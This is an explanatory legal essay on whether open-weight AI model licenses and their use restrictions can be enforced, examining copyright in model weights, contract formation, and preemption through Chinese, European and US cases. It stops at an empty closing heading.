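# Can AI model licenses be enforced? Weights, copyright and use restrictions

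## What model licenses say and which laws could back them

An AI model license sets out what other people may do with a trained model. Ordinary open-source software licenses let people run a program for any purpose. Many AI developers let anyone download, copy and change their model but forbid certain uses, such as military work or harassing people. Such a term is called a use restriction. In 2018, researchers proposed writing use restrictions into AI licenses, and McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) explain the appeal in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*. A research team that can't afford to have its own legal agreements drafted often has to choose between publishing its work with no restrictions and not publishing it. A ready-made license with use restrictions gives the team a middle option.

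Whether the restrictions bind anyone depends on what the developer still owns once the model is public and on who has agreed to which terms.

### What a developer hands over

A published model consists mainly of its weights (also called parameters), the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine the model's output. The weights come with code that loads them and uses them to compute answers, and usually with some documentation. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever its license allows. This is not the same as open source. In *Unlocking the Weights*, an August 2026 note for business clients, the law firm Cooley points out that open-weight models often come with custom terms on commercial use, branding and redistribution, while open-source software mostly comes with standard licenses that lawyers know well.

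The weights matter most because the code is easy to replace. Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters, runs on at least seven programs, including Apple's MLX, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The weights can't be swapped out this way because they are the product of the training run, and anyone without them has to train their own model.

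Someone who has a model's weights needs nothing further from the developer. Two Apple desktop computers can hold all of Muse Spark Open. A user who runs it there sends no prompts to Meta, and Meta can't shut the model off if it objects to what the user is doing. Meta gave the weights extra safety training before releasing them, but it also invites people to train the model further. After release, Meta's control over how people use the model depends on the license.

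### OpenRAIL

The first open license written specifically for a machine-learning model came out in 2022 with BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model from the research collaboration BigScience. The license is one of the OpenRAIL licenses (RAIL stands for Responsible AI License). The RAIL Initiative, a group that has promoted use restrictions since 2019, defines these licenses in *From RAIL to Open RAIL* as ones that offer the model free of charge and let people re-license it as they choose, provided that they pass on the use restrictions. BLOOM's restrictions cover the weights and models derived from them, but not the underlying code, which BigScience had obtained on open-source terms.

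Several versions followed within months. On August 18, BigScience (2022) published a general one that any developer could adopt. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion adapted it for their model, dropping two of the use restrictions. They kept a clause that required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model. BigScience had meant this for emergencies, in case a model had a critical flaw, but users worried that they would have to take every update at their own expense, even one that made the model worse. A revised template removed the requirement, according to the RAIL Initiative's FAQ.

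Stable Diffusion's restrictions sit in an appendix, Attachment A, which other people have since borrowed for their own work; AlphaNeural's *Attachment A* is one such copy. Users agree not to break the law with the model, not to exploit minors, and not to spread verifiably false information for the purpose of harming others. They also agree not to use it "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", or to let it make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. BigScience's license also rules out predicting whether a person will commit a crime, as McDuff and colleagues note. (How a court would apply wording as loose as "disparage" is a problem for later.)

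OpenRAIL stands out more for requiring users to pass on its restrictions than for the restrictions themselves. If a company downloads a model, trains it further and sells the result as a chatbot, OpenRAIL treats the chatbot as a derivative of the model. The company may sell it under its own commercial license, but that license must include the original restrictions, and so must the license of anyone who builds on the chatbot. The preamble of the *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License*, which covers a later Stable Diffusion model, requires derivative versions to carry "at minimum" the same restrictions. The RAIL Initiative compares this to copyleft, which some open-source licenses use to require that modified versions stay open source. Unlike those licenses, OpenRAIL licenses are not open source, as the initiative itself says, because the standard definition of open source rules out restrictions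 on fields of use.

The 2022 texts are still in circulation, but Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, has written its own Community License Agreement for newer work. The agreement was last updated on July 5, 2024 (Stability AI, 2024).

### Llama, and what Meta did next

Meta has used its own licenses for Llama, its family of open-weight language models, from the start. The newest, the *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025), took effect on April 5, 2025. It covers code and documentation as well as weights, and lets people use, copy, change and redistribute them for free. The license incorporates its use restrictions from a separate document, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*.

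That list is longer than OpenRAIL's and in places much broader. Under a heading about activities that risk death or bodily harm, it prohibits "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The same heading covers the operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies and heavy machinery, which includes much legitimate work. Users must not generate spam or disinformation, pass off the model's output as human, or remove its safety measures. Meta also grants no license for any multimodal Llama 4 model (such as one that handles images as well as text) to people domiciled in the European Union or companies with their principal place of business there. They can still be end users of someone else's product that contains such a model.

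Other terms protect Meta's commercial position. If a company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before Llama 4's release, the company must ask Meta for a separate license, which Meta may refuse at its discretion. Only that month counts, so as the license is worded, a startup that passes 700 million users two years later does not need one. Llama 2 had the same threshold, which Fortune (2023) described as a move to lock out rivals.

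Anyone who distributes Llama, or a product or service that contains it, must display "Built with Llama" and supply a copy of the license. Anyone who uses Llama, or just its output, to train or improve another model and then distributes that model must begin its name with "Llama". The Llama 2 license was much stricter, prohibiting people from using the model or its output to improve any other large language model.

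Meta still offers the Llama models on these terms, and in August 2026 it was telling developers who wanted to adapt one to follow the community license and the acceptable-use policy. But its new models have other names and licenses. *Life After Llama* recounts how Meta turned away from open weights earlier in 2026 with Muse Spark, a closed model. In August the company partly reversed course and released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license with no use restrictions, as Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model*. Muse Spark Open followed on October 15 under a new Muse Model License.

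Meta's announcement describes that license only as having "limited commercial terms". *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), a newsletter piece by a researcher who follows open models, gives more detail. Products must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept an acceptable-use policy. A revenue threshold, which Lambert puts at $20 million a month across a company's whole business, replaces the user threshold. By his reading, the terms also cover the model's output, which leaves it unclear whether developers can safely train other models on that output. Lambert calls the license "unproven in court". Although Meta may be retiring the Llama name, it still attaches use restrictions to its most capable open-weight model and has released only the small one without them.

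### Services, permissive licenses and the numbers

Two other arrangements help to show what is peculiar about these licenses.

The first is the hosted service, where the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and customers send in questions. The customer agrees to terms of service, and these often contain use restrictions too. McDuff and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, whose policies disallowed generating content for electoral campaigns. As text, such a rule looks much like a line from Llama's policy. In practice it has something behind it that a Llama restriction lacks, because the company receives every request and can close the account of a customer who breaks the rules, without asking a judge. (Other companies also run open-weight models as a service. Their customers get a hosted product, but the developer of the model isn't the one who controls access to it.)

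Permissive licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 are at the other end. They let anyone use, change and redistribute the material for any purpose, and require little more than keeping the copyright notice. The RAIL Initiative itself tells developers to consider an ordinary open-source license if they think their model is unlikely to do harm, but notes that those licenses were written for code and can be an awkward fit for models.

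The best count of each kind of license comes from McDuff and colleagues' survey of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. In January 2024 they found 174,163 model repositories with a license. Apache was the most common, at 38.1%, followed by RAIL licenses at 24.0%, while MIT accounted for 17.5%. The number of repositories with RAIL licenses had grown from 209 in September 2022 to 41,700. Another 3,566 used the Llama 2 license. The figure of about 40,000 repositories with use restrictions at the end of 2023 is based on this survey.

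That figure is now almost three years old and predates Llama 4 and all the Muse models. Even when it was new, it didn't show how many developers had chosen these licenses. Image generators made up the largest group under them, which the paper attributes to Stable Diffusion, and anyone who shares a modified Stable Diffusion has to keep the restrictions. Many of the 41,700 repositories are therefore probably descendants of a few models whose makers chose OpenRAIL, uploaded by people who had no choice about the license or never thought about it. Measured by downloads, RAIL licenses dropped to fourth place, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

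### Two ways to make a restriction stick

A developer who wants to enforce a use restriction can try copyright law or contract law. The RAIL Initiative mentions both, but advises developers to talk to the offender first and treat court as the exception. It also suggests asking the site that hosts an offending model to take it down. Such a request still depends partly on both kinds of law, because the Initiative's argument is that a site should cooperate since it can't risk hosting material that infringes someone's rights or breaches an agreement.

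A copyright license is permission to do something, such as copying, that would otherwise infringe copyright. Copyright binds everyone, so a person who copies a protected work without permission infringes even if they have never dealt with the owner or seen the license. A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce, and it generally binds only the people who made it.

A single license can contain both conditions, which limit the permission it grants, and promises, which lawyers call covenants. Breaking a condition can be copyright infringement, while breaking a covenant is only breach of contract. Suppose a woman tells her neighbor he may park in her driveway, but only until six. The time limit is a condition, so if his car is still there at seven, he is trespassing just as a stranger would be. Suppose instead she lets him park in return for his promise to sweep up the leaves. If he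 never does, she may have a claim against him for breaking his promise, but he still had permission to park.

The Llama 4 license uses the language of both conditions and promises. The 700-million-user clause reads like a condition, since a company above the threshold is "not authorized to exercise any of the rights" until Meta agrees. The exclusion of Europeans also reads like a condition, since the rights "are not being granted" to them. The ban on military use reads more like a promise, since it comes in a list that opens with "You agree you will not use". The license treats people as having agreed if they click "I Accept" or use the model.

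The Llama license also gives Meta a way to turn a breach of contract into a copyright claim. If a user breaches any term, Meta may terminate the agreement, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. Anyone who keeps copying the model after that does so without a license. But Meta first has to find out about the breach and decide to terminate. The license ends automatically in one case, when a user sues someone on the ground that Llama infringes the user's own rights.

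Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights at all. If it doesn't, a developer has no copyright permission to grant and no copyright claim against someone who uses the weights without agreeing to the license. It is left with contract claims against those who did agree. Meta seems to have drafted the Llama 4 license with this uncertainty in mind. The notice that must accompany every copy asserts copyright, but the license grants permission under Meta's "intellectual property or other rights" without specifying which rights those are.

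## Copyright in trained weights: the Douyin ruling and the wider debate

Few courts have had to decide what rights a developer has in its model's weights. Beijing's Intellectual Property Court did so on March 31, 2025, in a dispute between two app companies over filters that turn selfies into cartoons.

Douyin, which runs the Chinese version of TikTok, launched its filter on June 15, 2020. Seven weeks later, Yiruike added a filter with much the same effect to its camera app, B612. Douyin sued, alleging that Yiruike had copied the structure and parameters of its model. It claimed copyright infringement and unfair competition and sought more than 5 million yuan, according to 中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室's *科技法治典型案例集*, an official casebook of technology disputes in Beijing.

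The trial court had experts compare the two filters. The filters produced cartoons in a similar style, with the same flaws. The underlying models had nearly the same architecture (the arrangement of layers that process the image) and nearly the same data in their convolutional layers, which pick out visual patterns. Models trained separately normally start from different random numbers and end up with different weights, so such a match is hard to explain except by copying. Yiruike said an outside firm had developed its filter independently, but it never produced adequate records of the data or the training. The court awarded Douyin 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs.

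The appeal court upheld the judgment under Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause that requires businesses to respect commercial ethics. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025) reports the court's reasoning that Douyin had spent heavily on hand-drawn training pictures and computing power, and that the resulting model brought it users and income. The court also reasoned that Yiruike took the model without bearing those costs and then competed for the same users. In September 2025 the Supreme People's Court put the case on its list of typical cases, which it publishes so that courts across China apply the law consistently.

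National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the appeal court protected the model under unfair-competition law, not copyright. None of these three accounts explains why. The casebook records only that the trial court dismissed Douyin's other claims, and it mentions no appeal except Yiruike's, so the appeal judges may have had little reason to consider copyright. The case is good evidence that copying a competitor's weights can be unlawful in China, but much weaker evidence that copyright can't protect weights.

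The Douyin ruling also didn't involve a public license. Douyin hadn't offered its model for download, and Yiruike hadn't accepted any terms. Another dispute in the Beijing casebook is closer to an open-weight developer's situation. A data company had recorded 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech and published 200 of them under an open license. A second company then offered those 200 hours on its own website to attract new members. The Beijing Internet Court found no copyright in the collection because its selection and arrangement weren't original. But it treated respect for the open license as an important factor in judging commercial ethics, found unfair competition, and awarded 100,000 yuan plus costs.

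A Chinese developer might therefore use unfair-competition law against a business that ignores its model license. The judges in both cases looked at harm to the developer's business and to the market, so this approach is unlikely to help against someone who isn't a competitor, such as a man who uses a downloaded model to harass his ex-wife.

### Who wrote the numbers?

In the United States the main argument against copyright in weights is that nobody wrote them. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, start from the Copyright Office's policy on AI-generated material, which requires that a human had "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its traditional elements. The Office compares prompting an image generator to commissioning an artist, who decides how to carry out even detailed instructions.

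Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, think training is similar. Suppose researchers want a model that answers political questions from a conservative point of view. They collect conservative texts and train the model on them until its answers shift. They choose the data, the method and roughly what behavior they want, but an algorithm sets each of the model's billions of weights. Researchers can also edit a model directly, but these techniques change particular behaviors and leave most of the model as training made it.

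American courts have confirmed that a work needs a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, decided in March 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had tried to register a picture with his machine as its only author. The court declined to consider his argument that he was the author himself, because he had raised it too late. A developer who wanted to register weights would presumably name its engineers as authors. A court would then have to decide whether they had contributed enough, which is a harder question that the *Thaler* court did not address.

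Chinese courts have had more practice with cases where people and AI both contributed. In *改名“搬运”AI微短剧是否构成侵权？*, 何 and 郑 (2026) describe a Wuhan case about a 47-episode series whose pictures and voices came mainly from AI tools. The court found that copyright protected the series because its makers had planned the story, adjusted the prompts, discarded clips they didn't like and edited the rest. Other courts have been stricter. According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide, the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim in September 2025 because the plaintiff had no complete record of how the material was made. In November a Shanghai court held that a list-like prompt was only an idea. In *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*, 安 (2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court left the question out of its September 2026 opinion on AI disputes because views differed too widely.

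These cases concern what AI tools produce, but a developer could try to apply the Wuhan court's reasoning to weights. A training team also selects material, discards failed runs and keeps adjusting until it gets what it wants. But the Wuhan court relied on the makers' ability to foresee and control what viewers would see on the screen. Engineers have some control over how a model behaves, but they can't foresee the numbers in the file that other people copy.

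The second objection is that weights are functional. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection, however someone writes it down. Weights arguably fit that description, since all they do is turn an input into an output. Under a related rule in European law, expression dictated by technical function isn't original. In the Wolters Kluwer blog post *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, Sousa e Silva considers this a harder obstacle than authorship, because a weight can only be expressed as the number it is.

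The second objection may be too hasty. If engineers train the same model twice from different random starting points, they get two quite different sets of numbers that perform about equally well, so the function doesn't dictate the numbers. But this answer strengthens the first objection, because the differences between the two sets come from chance, and no engineer chose one set over the other for its expression.

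The best argument for protection compares weights to object code, the binary code that a computer runs. American courts have protected object code since the early 1980s, even though hardly anyone can read it. Someone who downloads a model copies the whole file exactly, as a software pirate would. But in many of the cases where courts found software elements too functional to protect, the defendant had copied only a part, such as an interface. Sousa e Silva adds that copyright can cover a text in an invented language, so an unusual form of expression doesn't rule out protection, and that high-level control over training might be enough to make someone an author.

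Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is mostly a translation. A program called a compiler converts programmers' source code into object code, and the copyright in the object code comes from what the programmers wrote. Weights have no equivalent of source code. The nearest thing is the training code together with the training data, but training doesn't translate these into weights the way a compiler translates source code, as the experiment with two random starting points shows. The developer also rarely owns most of the data.

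A developer could instead try to claim copyright in its selection of training data. US law protects a collection if someone selected or arranged its contents with a little creativity. Many datasets start from Common Crawl, a huge automated copy of the web, and developers filter them largely with software. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this is creative enough, though a careful manual selection might be. Even then, the copyright would cover only the dataset unless the developer could show that the model is substantially similar to it, and a file of weights looks nothing like a collection of web pages.

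The software that runs the model is a better candidate for copyright than the weights, since people wrote it, at least until recently. Holding that copyright wouldn't help a developer much, because users can run the model with other software. If a developer deliberately prevented this, Henderson and Lemley expect that others would lawfully reverse-engineer a replacement.

All this makes copyright in weights unlikely in the United States, at least for a large model trained mostly on web data. But this is a prediction about judges, and a judge who saw a company spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a file and a competitor copy it overnight might find the comparison to object code more persuasive than scholars do.

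### Rights that do not need an author

The European Union has a database right, separate from copyright, for people who invest substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database. It lasts 15 years and requires no creativity. The Wolters Kluwer post argues that this right covers weights, which would let a developer act against anyone who extracts or reuses a substantial part of them, including someone who distributes a retrained version.

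A database must consist of independent items that people can access individually. Anyone can look up a single weight in the file, but the number means nothing to a human reader. Sousa e Silva thinks a weight may still qualify. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted that a topographical map can be a database. It asked whether the extracted material has value for someone interested in it, even if that person isn't a typical user.

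The investment requirement is the bigger problem. In a dispute over horse-racing data, the Court held that investment in finding and collecting existing material counts, but investment in creating material doesn't. Training seems to create weights. Sousa e Silva concedes that the requirement is hard to meet, but suggests that weights represent information already in the training data, which training merely collects and organizes. But a weight isn't an item that someone found in the data and collected. Also, only people and companies based in the EU can hold the right, so Mistral in Paris might benefit from it, but Meta's American parent company couldn't.

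Britain has an unusual rule for works that a computer generates without a human author. Its 1988 copyright act treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create the work as the author. A company that organizes a training run fits that description quite well, though it would have to persuade a court that a file of weights is an original literary work. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation that included the option of abolishing the rule.

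Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It suits a company like OpenAI, which keeps the weights of its main models on its own servers, but it doesn't help a developer who puts weights on a public website. The speech-data company in Beijing also claimed trade-secret protection, and lost on that point because it had published the 200 hours of data itself.

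### Other people's works inside the weights

Courts have said more about whether weights contain works that belong to someone else than about whether a developer owns its weights. These are separate questions, but people sometimes cite rulings on the first as if they settled the second.

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the model had memorized the lyrics, meaning that its parameters contained them in a reproducible form, and treated this as copying under German law. A week earlier, England's High Court had rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs, finding that the model did not store or reproduce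 Getty's works.

The GEMA and Getty rulings are less contradictory than they look. In GEMA, the model reproduced lyrics almost word for word. Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy without containing a copy, as long as making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. It did not argue that the weights contained its pictures. Getty appealed, and in December 2026 ITBear's *Getty诉Stability AI版权案二审焦点在模型权重* (2026) identified the model weights as the focus of the appeal.

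Neither ruling gives the developer any right in its model. If a court finds Grönemeyer's lyrics in OpenAI's weights, he and his publisher have a claim against the company.

Henderson and Lemley describe a way for a developer to use memorization to its advantage, though they think no company will try it. The developer could write some text, train the model until it memorized the text, and then argue that anyone who copies the weights also copies the text. They call the idea technically dubious. It would also badly damage the developer's defense in other lawsuits, because the developer would have to argue, as its opponents do, that its weights are a compressed store of texts. AI companies facing copyright claims have insisted that memorization is rare; OpenAI told a New York court that the examples in the New York Times's complaint were "highly anomalous".

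### If copyright did cover weights

If a court accepted the object-code comparison, the developer would have a copyright to license. It would still have to show that a user who broke a use restriction had infringed that copyright, which depends largely on whether the restriction is a condition of the license or only a promise by the user. Two American cases illustrate the distinction.

Robert Jacobsen released software for model railroads under an open-source license that let people modify and distribute it if they credited the authors and described their changes. A company used some of the code in a commercial product without the credits. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, held that these requirements were conditions of the license, so Jacobsen could sue for copyright infringement and not just breach of contract. The decision matters for open licenses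 generally because a developer who charges nothing may struggle to prove financial loss from a broken contract.

Developers might conclude that they only need to draft their restrictions as conditions. *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) suggests otherwise. MDY sold a program called Glider that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically while the player was away. Blizzard, the game's maker, prohibited such programs in its terms of use and argued that players who used Glider infringed its copyright. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, disagreed. It held that breaking a license infringes copyright only if the user goes beyond the permission granted and does so in a way that involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work. Playing with a bot did not. (MDY still lost on a separate claim, because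 Glider got around Blizzard's system for detecting bots.)

A computer copies a program into its working memory to run it, so every player was copying Blizzard's game while using Glider. This supported Blizzard's case, but the court refused to treat it as decisive. Otherwise, a software company could turn anything it disliked into copyright infringement by making the license depend on users not doing it.

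The same reasoning fits a use restriction closely. Running Llama to write spam loads the weights into memory in the same way as running it to help with a wedding speech. Only the purpose differs, and copyright doesn't give the owner an exclusive right to control it. A restriction reworded from "you agree not to" to "this license applies only if you do not" would meet the first part of the Ninth Circuit's test but still fail the second.

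Restrictions on sharing a model would be easier to enforce through copyright than restrictions on using it. Distribution is one of the owner's exclusive rights, so OpenRAIL's requirement to pass on the use restrictions, or Meta's requirement to include its license with every copy, looks much like the terms in *Jacobsen*. Fine-tuning, or training a model further for a particular task, is less clear. It produces an altered copy of the weights, and adapting a work is also an exclusive right, so a license that allowed fine-tuning except for military purposes might pass the test. Oddly, a copyright claim could be easier to bring against a company that forgot to attach the license than against a person who used the model for harassment.

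Copyright misuse is a further defense against bans on using a model to build a competitor. Courts won't enforce a copyright that its owner is using to control something it doesn't cover. In the leading case, a software company had barred its licensee from developing competing software for 99 years. Henderson and Lemley expect the doctrine to defeat most attempts to enforce a no-competition term through copyright.

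The developer would do best to terminate the license first, which Meta may do after any breach. After that, each time a spammer's computer loaded Llama into memory, it would make an unlicensed copy, whatever the spammer used the model for.

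## Use restrictions as contract terms: a Llama model passed from hand to hand

Suppose Ana, a programmer, downloads Llama 4 from Meta's official page and clicks "I Accept". She fine-tunes it on thousands of text messages so that it writes like someone texting, then uploads it to a public site as ChattyBot, without the Llama license. Ben downloads ChattyBot and uses it on his own computer to send a stream of abusive messages to a local councillor. Meta's acceptable-use policy forbids harassment. American copyright law probably doesn't protect the weights, so Meta's main option is a claim for breach of contract, which it can bring only against someone who made a contract with it.

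### Who agreed to what

Ana accepted Meta's terms through clickwrap, meaning she had to actively agree to them before getting the model. American courts enforce such agreements. As Henderson and Lemley explain, the Ninth Circuit distinguished clickwrap from two weaker arrangements in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025). Browsewrap terms are posted somewhere on a website and supposedly bind anyone who uses it, but courts don't enforce them on that basis alone. With a sign-in wrap, a notice near the button tells users that they accept the terms by continuing. The court put sign-in wraps "somewhere in the middle".

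Meta can therefore sue Ana for leaving out the license, the "Built with Llama" notice and the required name. It would have more trouble holding her responsible for the harassment. Under the policy, users promise not to allow others to use the model for forbidden purposes, but Ana has never heard of Ben. A court would have to decide whether publishing a model without its terms counts as allowing whatever strangers do with it.

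Ben clicked nothing and saw no terms. Ana promised Meta that she would pass on the license, but Ben didn't take over her promise by downloading her file. Courts have occasionally let restrictions on a particular object or piece of software bind later owners. Henderson and Lemley note that courts dislike such restrictions when the person imposing them doesn't own the thing, and Meta may not own the weights.

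Even if Ana had put the license in a text file next to the weights, Ben might never have opened it. Meta would have a better case if he had read it. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the social media company X sued a business that scraped public posts (copied them automatically) and sold the data. Bright Data said it had closed its X account and no longer had a contract. Judge William Alsup held that X's terms still bound Bright Data because it knew the terms and kept scraping. Meta could likewise argue that Ben accepted the license by running the model, since under its terms, use counts as acceptance.

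One weakness in this argument is that Bright Data kept sending requests to X's computers, whereas Ben got his copy from Ana and never contacted Meta's. If Meta has no copyright in the weights, Ben doesn't need its permission to run them, so running them is poor evidence that he accepted an offer. Meta lost a similar argument in January 2024, when a federal court rejected its claim that Bright Data had broken the terms of Facebook and Instagram. The court's reason was that Bright Data had collected public posts without logging in.

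The position seems much the same in Austria. In *Licences for local AI models* (2025), Alexander Pabst of the law firm Schoenherr writes that under Austrian law someone would have to prove that the contract exists, and that license terms could hardly bind people who got a model through unofficial channels. He adds that a user has very little reason to argue that there was an agreement. This differs from ordinary open-source software, where a company that denies accepting the license admits that it copied protected code without permission, so it usually prefers to rely on the license and accept its terms. Without copyright in the weights, Ben doesn't need a license to copy them, so he loses nothing by denying that he accepted one.

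Even without a contract with Ben, Meta could try to sue him for interfering with its contract with Ana. Under California law, Meta would have to show that Ben knew about that contract and deliberately acted to make her break it. That might work if he had asked her to strip out the license, but not if he just found the file. If Ben had made money from ChattyBot, Meta might also claim unjust enrichment, which means seeking to recover a benefit that someone unfairly kept. Courts have often rejected such claims when they amount to a complaint about copying. Barry Sookman (2025), a technology lawyer, describes one such ruling in Ziff Davis's lawsuit against OpenAI.

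Laws against hacking don't help much either, even if Ben retrains the model to remove its safety training. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that people don't break the federal hacking statute merely by misusing access they lawfully have, and Ben already has the whole model on his computer. A separate law prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office has taken the position that getting around a model's guardrails, including by fine-tuning, doesn't count as breaking a lock.

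### When copyright law overrides a contract

Ana may have a defense, called preemption, even though she clicked. Contract law is state law in the United States, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that duplicate or obstruct it.

Under express preemption, which comes from section 301(a) of the Copyright Act, a state-law claim fails if the material is of a kind that copyright deals with and the claim protects a right equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Most courts ask whether the claim requires an extra element beyond copying, and whether that element makes it a different kind of claim. They disagree about whether a broken promise is enough.

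In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold a telephone directory database under a license that prohibited commercial use, and a customer used the listings commercially anyway. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced the license. It reasoned that a contract, unlike a copyright, doesn't bind strangers, so contract rights aren't equivalent to copyright. Most federal appeals courts take this approach, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

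The Second Circuit in New York reached the opposite result in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of taking its transcriptions and showing them in search results. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service, which prohibited copying. The court held that copyright law preempted the claim because Genius was trying to control reproduction, which copyright law already covers. Henderson and Lemley put the Sixth Circuit, and perhaps the Ninth, on this side as well.

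Courts have usually held that preemption covers more than copyright protects, so Meta may not escape it even if weights have no copyright at all. Otherwise a company could use a contract to regain what Congress had left free for everyone. The Eleventh Circuit has gone the other way at least once, ruling that copyright law didn't preempt a claim over stolen ideas because ideas fall outside its subject matter. Henderson and Lemley think that decision was wrong. If other courts followed it, a developer might do better by conceding that its weights are a mere process than by insisting that they are a creative work.

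The split matters more for Ana than for Ben. She broke terms about distributing and naming copies, which are close to copyright's exclusive rights, so a court following *Genius* might well throw out Meta's claim. Ben broke a use restriction, which is further from copyright and more likely to survive, but he never agreed to it.

Judge Alsup relied on a different kind of preemption in *X Corp.*, called conflict preemption. It bars a state-law claim that would obstruct Congress's aims, even if the state-law right isn't equivalent to a right under copyright law. He thought X's claims over scraped data would obstruct those aims for three reasons. X could exclude people from posts that belonged to its users, wipe out fair use (the rule that lets people copy protected works without permission for some purposes), and control material that copyright leaves free, such as user names and likes. Alsup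 objected to a "massive regime of adhesive terms", meaning standard terms that hundreds of millions of people have to take or leave. He said he was not concerned with a negotiated contract between two sophisticated parties.

The law professor Guy Rub argues in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, that this is the right question to ask about mass-market terms. He points out that asking it let Alsup avoid a series of Ninth Circuit rulings against express preemption of contract claims. The law firm Skadden (2024) called the decision arguably a significant departure from years of case law.

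An open-weight license is also a set of standard terms offered to everyone, and Heather Meeker's *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (2024) considers what the ruling could mean for open-source licenses. But the reasoning applies only partly to Llama, because X was trying to control posts that other people owned, and no user owns Llama's weights. The third reason applies much better, since Meta would be using a contract to control weights that copyright probably doesn't protect.

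An appeals court is unlikely to review Alsup's decision, because X and Bright Data told the court in June 2025 that they had agreed in principle to settle (MLex, 2025, *X Corp. nears settlement with Bright Data in US case over data-scraping*). Another judge in the same district has been more favorable to contracts. Reddit sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for scraping its forums, and Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court in March 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, quotes her finding that the claims arose partly from "contractual restrictions on the method and purpose of access". Her finding is encouraging for developers because a use restriction is also a restriction on purpose.

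Her order settled only which court would hear the case, and Anthropic raised preemption again in state court. At an August hearing, the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's argument that it was protecting its users' privacy, but didn't indicate how he would rule (Miller, 2026, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*). In New York, a federal judge dismissed Reddit's unfair-competition and unjust-enrichment claims against two other companies as preempted (Mealey's, 2026, *Judge*), though these weren't contract claims.

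Anthropic's position is awkward because the company also relies on terms of use. Henderson and Lemley predicted that AI companies in general would face this problem. Companies that scrape the web benefit from a broad rule of preemption when websites sue them, but the same rule would weaken the restrictions they put on their own models.

### Three restrictions compared

Now suppose Ben did click "I Accept", so Meta has a contract with him. Copyright law might preempt Meta's claim, depending heavily on which restriction he broke.

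A ban on building competing models is the most vulnerable restriction. Llama 2 had one, and many hosted services still do. Such a ban typically prohibits distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Henderson and Lemley find this almost identical to *Genius*, since the developer is again using a contract to control the copying of text it doesn't own. Alsup's reasoning also fits well, because AI companies defend their own training on other people's work as fair use, and the ban would deny that defense to anyone who trains on their models' answers. Courts that follow *ProCD* would be more willing to enforce the ban, though antitrust law might still prevent enforcement.

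A ban on commercial use is more likely to be enforced. The court in *ProCD* enforced such a term, and even some courts with a broad view of preemption have enforced promises to pay. A developer could argue that "no commercial use" really means "pay us first". Henderson and Lemley aren't fully convinced, because a developer that wanted payment could ask for it, while a flat ban keeps competitors out even if they would pay. Judge Alsup also counted X's wish to be paid against the company. But Judge Thompson found that Reddit's restriction on commercial scraping went beyond copyright, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026).

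The ban on harassment is the most likely of the three to survive, for two reasons. First, it isn't about copying. Meta would let Ben generate text messages and send them to the councillor. It objects to him harassing her, which gives a court the extra element it needs. Second, copyright law has no policy on harassment for a contract to obstruct. Alsup himself said that a social media company's claims to protect its users' privacy should survive, because protecting privacy isn't what copyright is for. Henderson and Lemley think the same should hold for terms against deception or election interference, unless a company is using them to disguise a commercial restriction.

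They are less sure what courts will actually do. If Alsup's approach spreads, a judge could decide that even a ban on harassment is part of a private copyright system for material that nobody owns. And some terms that look like responsible-use rules are about copying after all. Midjourney, an image generator, once warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and it cost the company money, "we're going to come find You". A claim under that term would look a lot like the ones that failed in *Genius* and *X Corp.*

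### Who may enforce the restriction, and what it means

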